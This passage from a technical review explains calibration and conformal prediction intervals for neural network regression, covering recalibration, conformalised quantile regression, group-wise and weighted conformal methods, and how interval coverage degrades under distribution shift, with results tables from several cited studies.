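For a 90% interval, the user finds the levels at which R equals 0.05 and 0.95 and uses the network's original quantiles at those levels as the endpoints.

Kuleshov and colleagues measured calibration error by summing the squared gaps between each level and the observed share. Recalibration reduced this error for an approximate Bayesian network on all eight public data sets, from an average of 0.125 to 0.030. If the sum runs over the levels 0.1 to 0.9, as their plots suggest, the typical gap fell from about 12 percentage points to about 6. For Bayesian linear regression, the error fell on six of the data sets and rose slightly on the other two.

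Recalibration is difficult when the predicted distribution is much too narrow. If the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 and the network predicts a standard deviation of 0.5, the true 0.95 quantile is 3.29 predicted standard deviations above the mean, which corresponds to a predicted level of 0.9995. The function R must then rise from 0.79 to 0.95 between the predicted levels 0.95 and 0.9995, and only the calibration cases in that narrow range determine its shape there.

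Variance scaling needs just one number. It multiplies every predicted σ by a constant s, and the constant that minimises the Gaussian NLL on the calibration set is given by

s² = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

In the example, s is 2, which corrects the intervals at every nominal level. Jordahn and colleagues used such a constant to repair collapsed variances. But scaling keeps the normal shape, so 99% intervals still cover too few outcomes if the noise has heavier tails, as Laplace noise does. Recalibration can also correct the shape if it is wrong in the same way at every input. Neither method guarantees coverage with a finite calibration set.

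### Split conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction does give such a guarantee. Barber and colleagues trace it to Papadopoulos and colleagues (2002) and Vovk and colleagues (2005). The simplest version turns a point prediction into an interval:

1. Train the network on one part of the data and set aside n cases for calibration.
2. Score each calibration case by its absolute error, |y − ŷ|.
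3. Sort the scores and take the one of rank k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. Call it Q.
4. For a new input, return ŷ ± Q.

With n = 19 and α = 0.1, k is 18, so Q is the 18th smallest score. This gives 90% coverage if the new case and the other 19 are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the 20 cases is equally probable. The new case's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20, and it is at most Q when its rank is 18 or lower, which has probability 18/20. This argument doesn't depend on the network's accuracy or the distribution of the noise.

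For other values of n, coverage is at least 1 − α, and at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1) if no two scores are equal. Independent draws from one source are exchangeable. If the calibration set is too small for rank k to exist, the interval is infinite. A finite 90% interval needs at least 9 calibration cases, and a finite 99% interval needs at least 99.

These intervals have the same width everywhere. To let the width vary, one can divide each absolute error by the σ that a variance network predicts, take Q from the sorted ratios and return μ ± Qσ. This also multiplies σ by a constant, but one taken from the sorted ratios at the required level instead of from their average square. With Laplace noise, Q at the 99% level is therefore larger than the normal multiplier, and coverage is correct despite the wrong assumption that the noise is normal. Romano and colleagues point out that an overfitted network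 has tiny training errors, so a spread estimated from them is a poor guide to where errors on new data will be large. Q then has to be large, and the widths adapt poorly to the input.

### Conformalised quantile regression

Romano, Patterson and Candès apply the same ranking to a quantile network. Each calibration case gets the score

E = max( L − y, y − U )

where L and U are the ends of the network's interval. Outside the interval, the score is the distance to the nearer end. Inside, it is minus that distance. For the interval [2, 6], a target of 7 scores 1 and a target of 5 scores −1. The score of rank k is again Q, and the corrected interval for a new input is

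[ L − Q, U + Q ]

Suppose that 14 of 19 calibration targets fall inside their 90% intervals and the other five miss by 0.1, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 2.0. The 18th smallest score is 0.8, so both ends of every new interval move outward by 0.8. If only one of the 19 had missed, the 18th smallest score would be negative and the intervals would narrow.

Romano and colleagues compared this method with others on the 11 data sets mentioned earlier, at the 90% level. Interval widths are in units of the target's mean absolute value.

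| Method | Average coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| Point prediction, constant width | 89.92% | 2.16 |
| Point prediction, width scaled by predicted error | 89.95% | 1.81 |
| Quantile network, uncorrected | 88.51% | 1.49 |
| Quantile network, conformalised | 90.05% | 1.40 |

The conformalised intervals were narrower than the uncorrected ones and had higher coverage, even though half of the training data was used for calibration. Romano and colleagues offer two explanations. The correction can narrow intervals that cover too much, and it let them tune the network's quantile levels for width without losing the coverage guarantee.

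The guarantee limits only the total miss rate, so the misses may fall mostly on one side of the interval. Calibrating each end separately at α/2 limits the miss rate on each side, but it raised the average width from 1.40 to 1.58.

A different correction stretches the interval in proportion to its width. Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2020), in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks*, train a network to output a median m as well as the two ends, and score each case by the factor that would make the interval just reach its target:

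c = max( (m − y)/(m − L), (y − m)/(U − m) )

For the interval [2, 6] with median 3 and a target of 7, the factor is 4/3. The factor of rank k then multiplies the distance from the median to each end. Both corrections have the same coverage guarantee. *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods* (Sesia and Candès, 2019) tested them on simulated and real data and found that the additive correction typically gave narrower intervals.

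### One calibration set and its coverage

The guaranteed 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new cases. A user normally has one calibration set, and *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains that the coverage it gives, even on unlimited new data, is a random quantity. If the scores are continuous, this coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1, as *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows. For 90% intervals, that distribution gives these figures:

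| Calibration cases | Rank used | Standard deviation of coverage | Chance of coverage below 85% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 18 | 6.5 points | 20% |
| 99 | 90 | 3.0 points | 6% |
| 499 | 450 | 1.3 points | under 0.1% |
| 999 | 900 | 0.9 points | practically zero |

With 1,000 calibration cases, coverage lies between 88% and 92% with about 96% probability, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). *A Gentle Introduction* describes 1,000 cases as sufficient for most purposes. Measuring coverage on a finite test set adds random variation.

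A user who can't accept an unlucky calibration set can ask for a stronger guarantee. Kivaranovic and colleagues train K networks at different nominal levels and select one that covers at least 1 − α of the calibration cases. The probability that its true coverage is below 1 − α − ε is at most

K × exp( −2ε²n )

With ten networks and 1,000 calibration cases, coverage has at most a 7% chance of falling below 85%. A simpler option is to use a higher-ranked score. With 99 calibration cases, taking the 95th smallest score instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage for 97% of calibration sets, but it also raises average coverage to 95% and widens the intervals.

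### Results on random splits

Dewolf, De Baets and Waegeman (2021), in *Valid prediction intervals for regression problems*, compared Bayesian methods, ensembles, networks trained to output intervals or quantiles, and conformal methods. Performance varied widely across data sets, which they attribute to data that violated the assumptions of some methods. According to a summary by Lawal and colleagues, conformal calibration restored nominal coverage.

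*A Large-Scale Study of Probabilistic Calibration in Neural Network Regression* (2023) compares conformal methods and recalibration, both applied after training, with regularisation, which adds a calibration term to the training loss. The University of Mons (UMONS, 2025) reports that in a large comparison of these three approaches for Dheur's doctoral thesis, the corrections applied after training consistently gave the best calibration. In *Probabilistic Calibration by Design for Neural Network Regression*, Dheur and Ben Taieb (2024) agree that these corrections calibrate better, but object that they are completely independent of how the network was trained.

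Conformal methods reach nominal coverage in these tests, as expected, because a random split makes the calibration and test cases exchangeable and the theorem therefore applies. Recalibration should do nearly as well with a large calibration set, because it also takes quantiles from sorted calibration cases. For the 0.95 quantile, it uses roughly the case of rank 0.95n, while the conformal rule uses rank 0.95(n + 1). The comparisons are more informative about interval widths and about how far uncorrected methods can be from nominal coverage.

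### When the calibration cases are too easy

An experiment by Lawal and colleagues shows how an ordinary random split can invalidate the guarantee. They used NASA's simulated turbofan engine data, in which each engine has many rows, one for each recorded point in its life. The goal is to predict how many operating cycles a new engine has left before failure, capped at 125.

They trained each model on 80% of the training rows and calibrated it on the other 20%. In one version, they put whole engines into the calibration set. In the other, they drew rows at random, so most engines had rows in both parts. The test engines were new to the model in both versions. The table shows the results for 95% intervals, with widths as a share of the target's range.

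| Method | Coverage: engines / rows | Coverage in the worst band of remaining life: engines / rows | Mean width: engines / rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width, boosted trees | 96% / 90% | 90% / 78% | 66% / 50% |
| Conformalised quantile regression, boosted trees | 95% / 93% | 85% / 81% | 54% / 48% |
| Scaled residuals, Gaussian process | 96% / 91% | 91% / 80% | 74% / 52% |

With row-level calibration, the constant-width intervals missed 10% of new engines' rows, twice the intended rate. The model had already trained on other rows from the calibration engines, so its errors there were smaller than on new engines, and Q was too small. A test set of rows selected at random in the same way would hide the problem, because the model's errors on it would be just as small.

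The underlying models were boosted decision trees and a Gaussian process, but the argument applies to any type of model when several rows come from one patient, machine or place and the predictions concern new ones. Even with whole engines held out, the theorem doesn't strictly hold for single rows, because rows from one engine resemble each other. A calibration set of 1,000 rows from ten engines can therefore be much less reliable than the standard deviations in the table above suggest.

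### Why no method can guarantee coverage at every input

A doctor's 95% intervals could miss the true value for every patient under 25 and still have 95% marginal coverage, if coverage among older patients were high enough. Barber and colleagues use this example to explain why patients would want conditional coverage. But no method can guarantee conditional coverage for every data distribution and keep its intervals narrow enough to be useful.

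Suppose a method guaranteed coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Consider an input x from a continuous range, where any exact value has practically no chance of appearing in the data. Targets near x might behave like those a little further away, or they might be a million units higher within a tiny neighbourhood of x. If the neighbourhood is small enough, the training and calibration data almost certainly contain no case from it. The method then receives the same data in both situations and returns the same interval at x, so the interval has to be wide enough to cover both. The same argument works for any distance, so no finite width is enough. Earlier results by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman show that the expected width must be infinite at almost every input, except for values that occur with positive probability.

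Barber and colleagues therefore examined a weaker requirement, 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use 99.5% intervals. These miss 0.5% of all cases, so even if all the misses fell in a single group with 10% of the population, its miss rate would be only 5%. For normal noise, 99.5% intervals are 43% wider than 95% intervals. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better. If the groups can be as small as 1%, the same approach requires 99.95% intervals, which are 78% wider than 95% intervals.

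This impossibility result applies when the guarantee must hold for all possible groups at once. Useful guarantees are possible for a limited family of groups, such as patients similar to a given patient. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median, so estimating either of these instead of an individual outcome does not avoid the difficulty.

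The other option is to make assumptions about the data. Wu and Politis (2025), in *Calibration Prediction Interval for Non-parametric Regression and Neural Networks*, assume that the target's distribution changes continuously with the input, which excludes the isolated jump in the argument above. They choose a grid of target values and train a separate network for each one to predict the probability that the target is at or below it. They then put these probabilities in order and use as the interval's endpoints two grid values whose probabilities differ by at least 1 − α. Despite its name, the method uses no calibration set. Its coverage approaches the nominal level as the sample grows, but a guarantee for a fixed amount of data requires further conditions that are hard to check.

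### One correction for all inputs

Conformalised quantile regression adds the same Q at every input, so it can correct average coverage but not differences in coverage between inputs, and it can even create such differences. In the earlier example, the noise has standard deviation 1 for half of all inputs and 3 for the other half. If a quantile network's 90% intervals are 20% too narrow everywhere, they cover 81% of targets in each half. Moving both ends of every interval outward by 0.53 restores 90% coverage overall, but coverage becomes 94% in the quiet half and 86% in the noisy half, because 0.53 is a larger fraction of the width of the quiet half's intervals.

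The proportional correction would multiply all these widths by 1.25 and give 90% coverage in both halves. If the intervals were instead too short by 0.4 at each end, the additive correction would be exact, and the proportional one would leave coverage at 87% in the quiet half and 93% in the noisy half. An overfitted network can have errors of both kinds, and its intervals can also be in the wrong place for some inputs.

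Dubey, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Local Conformal Predictions for Calibrated Surrogates*, found much larger differences in particle physics. Their networks replace a slow calculation of scattering amplitudes, which determine how likely each collision outcome is. The main test used simulated collisions that produce a Z boson and a gluon, with about 200,000 for training, 5,000 for calibration and 600,000 for testing. The targets contained no noise, so all errors came from the networks.

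A variance network's 68% intervals covered practically all targets when the combined mass of the two particles was below about 200 GeV, but less than half in some regions above 600 GeV. Most collisions have a low mass, so marginal coverage was too high. Conformal calibration brought it to the nominal level by narrowing all the intervals, which brought coverage closer to 68% at low masses but reduced it further at high masses. Scaling the correction by the predicted σ did not fix this. In a harder version with two gluons, the coverage of the quantile network's 68% intervals fell below 20% at high masses, and the conformal correction lowered it further.

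### Separate corrections for groups and regions

Group-wise calibration, also known as Mondrian conformal prediction, computes a separate Q for each group from that group's calibration cases. The coverage guarantee then holds within every group. In the example with two noise levels, calibrating each half separately gives 90% coverage in both.

Correcting each group separately leaves fewer calibration cases for each correction. If 1,000 cases are spread evenly over ten groups, each group has 100, and the standard deviation of its coverage is about 3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 for a single correction using all 1,000. A group with fewer than 9 cases has no finite 90% interval. The user must also be able to identify a new case's group before its target is known. Coverage can still vary among inputs within a group.

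Dubey and colleagues avoid hard boundaries between groups. They define ten windows along the mass range, generate 100 fresh labelled cases in each and compute a correction for each window. Interpolating between windows gives a correction q(x) that changes smoothly with the input. They then subtract q(x) from every calibration score, take Q from the adjusted scores as usual, and return

[ L − q(x) − Q, U + q(x) + Q ]

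Marginal coverage is still guaranteed because q(x) doesn't depend on the calibration cases. Coverage of the 68% intervals stayed close to nominal over nearly the whole mass range, but fluctuated by about 10 percentage points around 800 GeV, where data were sparse.

The comparison favours this method somewhat, because it used 1,000 extra labelled cases, many from regions that the other methods' calibration data barely included. In physics, a slow but exact program can supply such cases on demand, but a hospital can't generate more patients with a rare condition. Choosing the regions also takes care, because placing the windows along two variables instead of one made coverage worse.

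### Orthogonal quantile regression

Group-wise calibration corrects a finished network. Feldman, Bates and Romano (2021), in *Improving Conditional Coverage via Orthogonal Quantile Regression*, try to make coverage more even during training. They start from a simple property. If an interval covers 90% of targets at every input, wide intervals miss as often as narrow ones, so whether an interval contains its target is statistically independent of its width. Their loss is

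pinball loss + γ × | correlation between width and coverage |

where coverage is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The count of hits must be smoothed to give a useful gradient, as in the quality-driven loss, and the batches must be large enough to estimate a correlation. With unlimited data, the true quantiles still minimise this loss, because their correlation is zero.

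In the first test, 80% of the cases belonged to a majority group and 20% to a noisier minority. The network had 50 inputs, one of which gave the group, and was trained on 5,040 rows. The table shows results for 90% intervals without conformal correction, averaged over 30 random splits.

| Group | Coverage, pinball loss only | Coverage, with penalty | Mean width, pinball loss only | Mean width, with penalty |
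|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 79.6% | 87.2% | 1.59 | 1.62 |
| Minority | 66.3% | 82.6% | 6.45 | 9.18 |

The gap between the groups shrank from 13 points to 5. The penalty also delayed overfitting, so the network could train for longer, which may explain why coverage in the majority group rose with hardly any increase in interval width.

Feldman and colleagues then added the penalty to conformalised quantile regression on nine real data sets. Marginal coverage was about 90% with and without it. The penalty reduced the correlation between width and coverage on all nine, by 14% to 77%, as expected, since the network was trained to reduce it. They also searched for the slice of the input space with the lowest coverage, which the penalty doesn't target directly. The gap between coverage in that slice and overall coverage shrank on six data sets and grew on three. The intervals became 6% to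 31% wider on eight data sets, and 2.7 times as wide on the naval data, where the gap grew by 77%.

Conditional coverage requires interval width and coverage to be independent, but their independence doesn't guarantee conditional coverage. Constant-width intervals trivially satisfy the requirement, yet in the example with two noise levels they miss far more often in the noisy half. The penalty could therefore push a network towards intervals whose width carries less information about the noise. This might have happened on the naval data, though the results don't establish it. Interval scores would show whether the extra width was worthwhile, but the comparison includes only coverage, width and measures of unevenness.

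### Measuring uneven coverage

The correlation between width and coverage is also a simple diagnostic, because it requires no choice of groups. It can be small even when coverage is uneven. In the example where the additive correction left coverage at 94% and 86%, the correlation is only −0.12. With 1,000 test cases its standard error is about 0.03, so a test could still detect it. HSIC, another measure, also detects nonlinear dependence, such as misses concentrated among both the narrowest and the widest intervals. Neither measure can find a group with low coverage if its intervals have the same widths as everyone else's.

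Searching for the slice of the data with the lowest coverage can find such a group. The usual method tries many directions in the input space and, for each one, defines slices as the cases between two parallel planes. It reports the lowest coverage among slices that contain a minimum share of the cases. This figure is too low on average because it is the minimum of many noisy estimates. Finding the slice on one half of the test data and measuring its coverage on the other half removes this bias.

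Coverage within predefined groups is easier to interpret if the groups are large. Dubey and colleagues had 600,000 test cases, so they could divide them finely by mass. In a bin with 1% of the cases, the measured coverage of 68% intervals has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, so sampling error can't explain a coverage of 50%.

The groups should depend on the inputs, not on the target. Suppose the target is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the inputs. The best 90% interval is then ±1.645 for every case. It covers all targets near zero and none above 1.645, so grouping by target would suggest a severe failure even though coverage is exactly 90% at every input. The turbofan experiment's bands of remaining life group cases by target, so the 90% coverage in the worst band under engine-level calibration is not in itself evidence of poor conditional coverage. The fall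 to 78% under row-level calibration is still informative, because both versions used the same bands and the same test engines.

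## What happens to coverage when the inputs change

Conformal calibration guarantees coverage only if new cases are exchangeable with the calibration cases, and in practice they often aren't. A hospital may use a model that another hospital developed, and a sensor's readings drift as it ages. Such differences between new and calibration cases are called distribution shift. Distribution shift can cut the coverage of well-calibrated 95% intervals in half, although the size of the drop depends heavily on what has changed.

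### New proportions, new inputs and new relations

New data may contain the same kinds of input in different proportions. In the earlier example with two noise levels, the constant interval of ±3.85 covers 90% of targets when quiet and noisy inputs are equally common. If 90% of new inputs are noisy, it covers only 82%. Intervals fitted separately to each noise level still cover 90%, so good conditional coverage protects against this kind of change. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested classifiers on 26 groups of images mixed in random proportions. Standard conformal prediction covered less than its target in some mixtures, while a correction based on the worst group covered far too much in all of them. The same argument applies to intervals.

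New inputs may also lie outside the training range, as when engineers predict the strength of year-old concrete from tests on month-old samples. The relation between age and strength may be stable, but the training data contain no labelled samples of that age. Angelopoulos and colleagues use the term covariate shift for any change in the distribution of the inputs that leaves the target's distribution at each input unchanged. The term covers both changes in the proportions of familiar inputs and inputs outside the training range.

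Finally, the relation between inputs and targets may change, so that the same input has a different target. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation 1 and every target rises by 1. Intervals that used to cover 90% of targets now cover 74%, and the change can't be detected from the inputs alone.

### What networks do outside the training range

Most of the networks described so far use ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and a weighted sum of their inputs. A network of these units is piecewise linear. Along any straight path away from the data, each unit's output eventually stays either at zero or above it, and from that point the network's output is a straight line. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, found that this happens almost immediately outside the training range, where straight lines explained more than 99% of the variance of the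 networks' predictions. They also proved that in very wide two-layer networks the slope approaches a constant, and that the difference between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/distance.

The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They extrapolated linear functions well, but only if the training data extended in every direction from the origin. When some inputs had only one sign, or one input was constant, the errors were much larger.

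*Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports that a network using GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, diverged in both directions. Each GELU unit is nearly linear on one side and nearly zero on the other, but the network presumably contains units facing each way. Tanh units level off on both sides, and Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated well only when the true function had a similar shape.

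Beyond the training data, both ends of the interval from a quantile network with ReLU units continue as straight lines. If they are converging at the edge of the data, they cross further out. In a variance network, the raw variance output continues as a straight line, and taking its exponential makes the predicted variance grow or shrink exponentially. If the raw output falls by 1 for every standard deviation of the input, moving three standard deviations further out makes the predicted variance about 20 times smaller and the interval about 4.5 times narrower. There are no training cases there to correct the slope. To counter this, PI3NN starts its width networks from large values, but that doesn't guarantee wide intervals far from the data.

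Ensembles help only if their members extrapolate differently. Suppose the true function is x² and the training inputs end at x = 1. At x = 1 + d, a network that continues in a straight line predicts 1 + 2d, while the true value is 1 + 2d + d². If the members' slopes have a standard deviation of 0.2, their predictions have a standard deviation of 0.2d. At d = 2 this is only 0.4, although every prediction is about 4 too low.

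### Calibrated intervals on new images

*How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) is an early and broad test of interval coverage when the inputs change. Its networks predict a number from a small image, such as the count of cells under a microscope. They all use ResNet34, a standard 34-layer image network, and were trained on between 6,592 and 20,614 images. The additive conformal correction, computed on validation images, gave every method's 90% intervals exactly 90% coverage on those images. The table shows coverage on the test images, averaged over five models or ensembles.

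| Data set and change | Constant width | Quantile network | Variance network | Ensemble of point predictions | Ensemble of variance networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells: no shift | 91% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Cells-Tails: trained on counts of 50–150, tested on 1–200 | 55% | 52% | 54% | 50% | 59% |
| Cells-Gap: counts between 50 and 150 missing from training | 64% | 64% | 66% | 68% | 71% |
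| ChairAngle-Tails: trained on 15–75°, tested on 0–90° | 62% | 66% | 62% | 61% | 62% |
| Wealth from satellite images: new African countries | 87% | 82% | 84% | 87% | 87% |
| Heart chamber volume: small to large | 60% | 71% | 73% | 71% | 80% |
| Brain tumour size: new scans | 89% | 88% | 87% | 88% | 87% |
| Skin lesion size: Austria to Australia | 71% | 72% | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Cell nuclei in tissue: new hospital | 84% | 68% | 59% | 81% | 55% |
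| Building area: two US cities to rural Austria | 64% | 76% | 70% | 77% | 81% |

Overall coverage on the synthetic datasets understates the failure outside the training range, because many test images still lie inside it. In ChairAngle-Tails, two-thirds of the test images are inside. A method that covered 90% of those and none of the others would have 60% coverage overall. Four of the five methods covered 61% or 62%, so their intervals almost never contained the true angle when it was outside the training range. In Cells-Tails, about half of the test images are inside, so by the same calculation the ensemble of variance networks covered roughly a quarter of the others. When Gustafsson and colleagues widened the range of test images in steps, coverage fell with each step.

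No method reached 90% coverage on any of the six real data sets. The brain scans are the weakest evidence of a shift effect, because the researchers split them at random. The 6,116 validation images come from only about 90 scans, so chance could explain a shortfall of 1 to 3 percentage points.

Adaptive widths can give worse coverage than constant ones, as they did on the tissue images. On the validation images, the variance network's intervals were on average 22% wider than the constant-width intervals. On images from the new hospital, the network's intervals covered 59% of targets, while the constant-width intervals covered 84%. Gustafsson and colleagues have no explanation for this. The network was not trained on images from that hospital and may have predicted variances that were too small for them.

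All of these results come from one type of network with the same settings for every data set, so careful tuning might have changed some figures. The lack of tuning is unlikely to explain the pattern, since the same networks had the right coverage when the inputs did not change.

### Declining to answer on unfamiliar images

A model could give no interval when it can't give a reliable one. Gustafsson and colleagues fitted a mixture of four normal distributions to the 512 numbers that ResNet34 computes from each training image before its output layers. The model gave no interval for an image if its density under this mixture was lower than that of 95% of the validation images.

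Withholding predictions for some images worked very well on the synthetic data. For the variance network on Cells-Tails, coverage rose from 54% to 89%, and the model made predictions for 54% of images, close to the share inside the training range. On the real data, it barely helped. For heart volumes, predictions were withheld for 29% of images, and coverage rose only from 73% to 75%. For the tissue images, they were withheld for 9%, and coverage stayed at about 60%. Using a score based on the distance to the nearest training images lowered coverage on the building data from 70% to 65%.

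Gustafsson and colleagues suspect that real images need a better density model. But even a perfect one can only detect unusual images. If the relation between image and target also differs between hospitals or countries, the intervals for ordinary-looking images will be wrong too.

The predicted variance did not reliably identify unfamiliar images. On Cells-Gap, about half of the test images had cell counts that did not appear in the training data, yet a threshold that excluded the 5% of validation images with the highest variance excluded only 2.5% of the test images.

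### Engineering data with three degrees of shift

Lawal and colleagues compared 12 methods on seven engineering data sets, using 95% intervals. For most data sets, they chose a physical quantity, such as temperature or speed, and split the data into training and test sets in three ways. The split without shift was random. Under soft shift, rows with higher values of the quantity were less likely to enter the training set. The probability fell from 82% at one standard deviation below the average to 18% at one standard deviation above. The remaining rows formed the test set, so the two sets overlapped, but the test set had a larger share of high values.

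Under hard shift, five of the data sets required extrapolation:

- concrete older than 28 days, after training on younger samples
- buildings with 40% glazing, after training on 25% or less
- a power plant's output in the hottest quarter of hours
- the resistance of yachts at higher speeds than in training
- the wear of a naval gas turbine at 24 to 27 knots, after training on 21 or less

In the other two, the inputs were familiar but their relation to the target had changed. One was the turbofan data, where the test set included a type of fault missing from training. The other came from a cheap air-quality sensor, with training data from before December 2004 and test data from the following months.

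The table gives average coverage over the seven data sets for seven of the methods. Widths and errors are given as fractions of the target's range. The conformalised quantile regression here adjusts the predictions of boosted decision trees, not a neural network.

| Method | Coverage, no shift | Soft shift | Worst group, soft shift | Hard shift | Mean width, hard shift | Typical error, no shift / hard shift |
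|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile network | 90% | 85% | 77% | 46% | 27% | 5% / 39% |
| Variational Bayesian network | 96% | 90% | 81% | 54% | 29% | 6% / 30% |
| Dropout network | 96% | 93% | 85% | 65% | 31% | 5% / 23% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 81% | 60% | 41% | 5% / 36% |
| Constant width, boosted trees | 96% | 89% | 79% | 48% | 22% | 5% / 18% |
| Conformalised quantile regression, boosted trees | 96% | 91% | 83% | 56% | 31% | 5% / 19% |
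| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 90% | 75% | 67% | 5% / 21% |

Under soft shift, average coverage fell by 2 to 7 points, but most methods covered 5 to 10 points less in their worst group than on average. For concrete, yachts and the naval turbine, the groups were bands of the shift quantity, so the worst group was the one furthest from the training data. Part of the gap is due to chance, because the worst-group figure is the lowest of three to five, and some groups may have as few as 15 cases.

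Hard shift reduced coverage much more, especially when the models had to extrapolate. Averaged over the 11 methods that always give an interval, coverage was 46% on the five extrapolation data sets and 81% on the other two. No method was consistently best. The differences between methods in the interval score could be due to chance, although seven data sets are enough to detect only large differences.

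The Gaussian process, a statistical model that assumes nearby inputs have similar targets, had the best coverage because its intervals widen as inputs move away from the data. However, the intervals spanned two-thirds of the target's range on average. How fast they widen depends on the kernel, the function that defines similarity between inputs. Changing the kernel lowered coverage from 100% to 54% on the naval data and raised it from 25% to 72% on the building data.

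*SteelAgent* (2026) reports a similar failure under a different kind of shift. It used conformalised boosted trees to predict the tensile strength of steel. When the test data came from a source absent from training, coverage of the 90% intervals fell 52.4 points short, to about 38%.

### Why the intervals failed

The growth in prediction error explains much of the lost coverage. Lawal and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two across 77 combinations of method and data set. If errors are normal and the interval's width stays the same, a 95% interval covers 84% of outcomes when errors grow by a factor of 1.4, 67% when they double and 11% when they grow by a factor of 14. In the experiment, errors grew by a median factor of 1.4 for the power plant and the turbofans, 2 for the air sensor, 3.6 for concrete, 5.6 for the buildings, 14 for the naval turbine and 70 for the yachts.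 Gustafsson and colleagues also found that coverage generally fell further where errors grew more, with the tissue images as the clear exception.

A method can avoid this loss only if its intervals widen as its errors grow. Tree-based intervals didn't widen, because a decision tree's predictions and quantiles stay constant beyond the training range. The buildings' average heating load at 40% glazing was 25.4 kWh/m². The conformalised trees predicted 22.8, the value they had learned at 25% glazing, and their intervals covered 4% of the targets. The deep ensemble continued the trend and predicted 24.5. ReLU networks extrapolate roughly linearly, which worked well for this nearly straight trend but produced large errors elsewhere. Over all seven data sets, the deep ensemble and the quantile network had the largest point errors.

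Under hard shift, the deep ensemble's members tended to disagree more where their errors were larger, which made the intervals wider there. The rank correlation between interval width and absolute error, computed within each data set, had a median of 0.65. But the intervals were still too narrow, and coverage was only 60%.

Multiplying all the widths by a suitable constant would raise coverage, but finding that constant requires labelled data from the new conditions. Lawal and colleagues did not test whether a constant fitted on the old data would help. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, tested this for single variance networks, measuring the Gaussian NLL. On weather data from new stations and periods, scaling worsened the median NLL from 1.64 to 2.25. On corrupted photographs of faces, it improved the NLL only slightly, from 8.36 to 7.63, compared with about 0.4 on uncorrupted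 photographs.

The paper's own method, TrustMix, measures how far an input's features are from those of the training data. As the distance grows, it gradually replaces the network's prediction with a fallback, by default a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the network's predictions on the training set. It learns how to make this shift from ordinary validation data. TrustMix lowered the NLL to 0.24 on the weather data and 1.57 on the photographs, but it did not improve coverage, which was similar to that of the other methods on faces and text and slightly lower on the weather data and a data set on ships' engines.

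The fallback also assumes that new targets resemble the training targets. If a network is trained on counts spread evenly from 50 to 150, the fallback has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 29, so its 90% interval runs from about 52 to 148. On Cells-Tails, this interval would miss every count outside the training range.

Tuning settings on the old data doesn't solve the problem either. In the engineering study, settings that improved the interval score on validation data also tended to improve it without shift (rank correlation 0.33) and under soft shift (0.40). Under hard shift the correlation was 0.04, and tuned models beat the default settings in 49% of cases.

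The experiments by Lawal and colleagues are small by the standards of deep learning, with at most 3,000 training rows (154 for the yachts) and networks with two hidden layers. Four of the seven data sets come from simulators or towing tanks, and each has a single cut-off between familiar and new conditions. The average coverage figures are therefore a poor guide to other applications, where coverage may fall by much less or much more.

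### Weighted conformal prediction

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, adapted conformal calibration to changes in the inputs. Their method gives more weight to calibration cases that are more common in the new data. The weight is the density ratio

w(x) = (density of x in the new data) / (density of x in the old data)

For a new input x, each calibration case i receives the share

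pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / ( w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x) )

The correction Q is the smallest score for which the cases with scores up to Q have a total share of at least 1 − α. With equal weights, this is the ordinary conformal rule.

In the example with two noise levels, suppose the share of noisy inputs rises from 50% to 90%. Noisy calibration cases get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and quiet ones get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. With many calibration cases, the constant-width interval grows from ±3.85 to ±4.78, which restores 90% coverage in the new mixture.

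The new case also has a share of the total weight, but its score is unknown, so the method treats that score as infinitely large. If the new case's share exceeds α, the calibration cases' shares add up to less than 1 − α and the interval is infinite, which amounts to giving no answer. For a 95% interval, this happens when the new case's weight is more than a nineteenth of the calibration cases' total weight.

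The guarantee requires the true density ratio, which users rarely know. They can estimate it by training a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones. If the classifier gives an input probability c of being new, the estimated ratio is proportional to c/(1 − c). Training the classifier requires new inputs but not their targets.

Unequal weights also make the calibration set less informative. A common measure is the effective sample size,

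( Σ w(xᵢ) )² / Σ w(xᵢ)²

which is 610 for 1,000 calibration cases in the example. According to *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026), weighting has become the standard tool for covariate shift, but its guarantee is still only an average over calibration sets. In an example there, one group of inputs has a ratio of about 21, and any bound that scales with the largest ratio treats the calibration set as if it were 21 times smaller.

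Lawal and colleagues applied the weights to their conformalised trees. The table shows how often the method gave no finite interval and how often its finite intervals contained the target.

| Data set | Effective sample size, soft shift | Declined, soft shift | Declined, hard shift | Coverage when it answered, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 38 | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Buildings | 12 | 54% | 100% | no answers |
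| Power plant | 172 | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Yachts | 7 | 76% | 100% | no answers |
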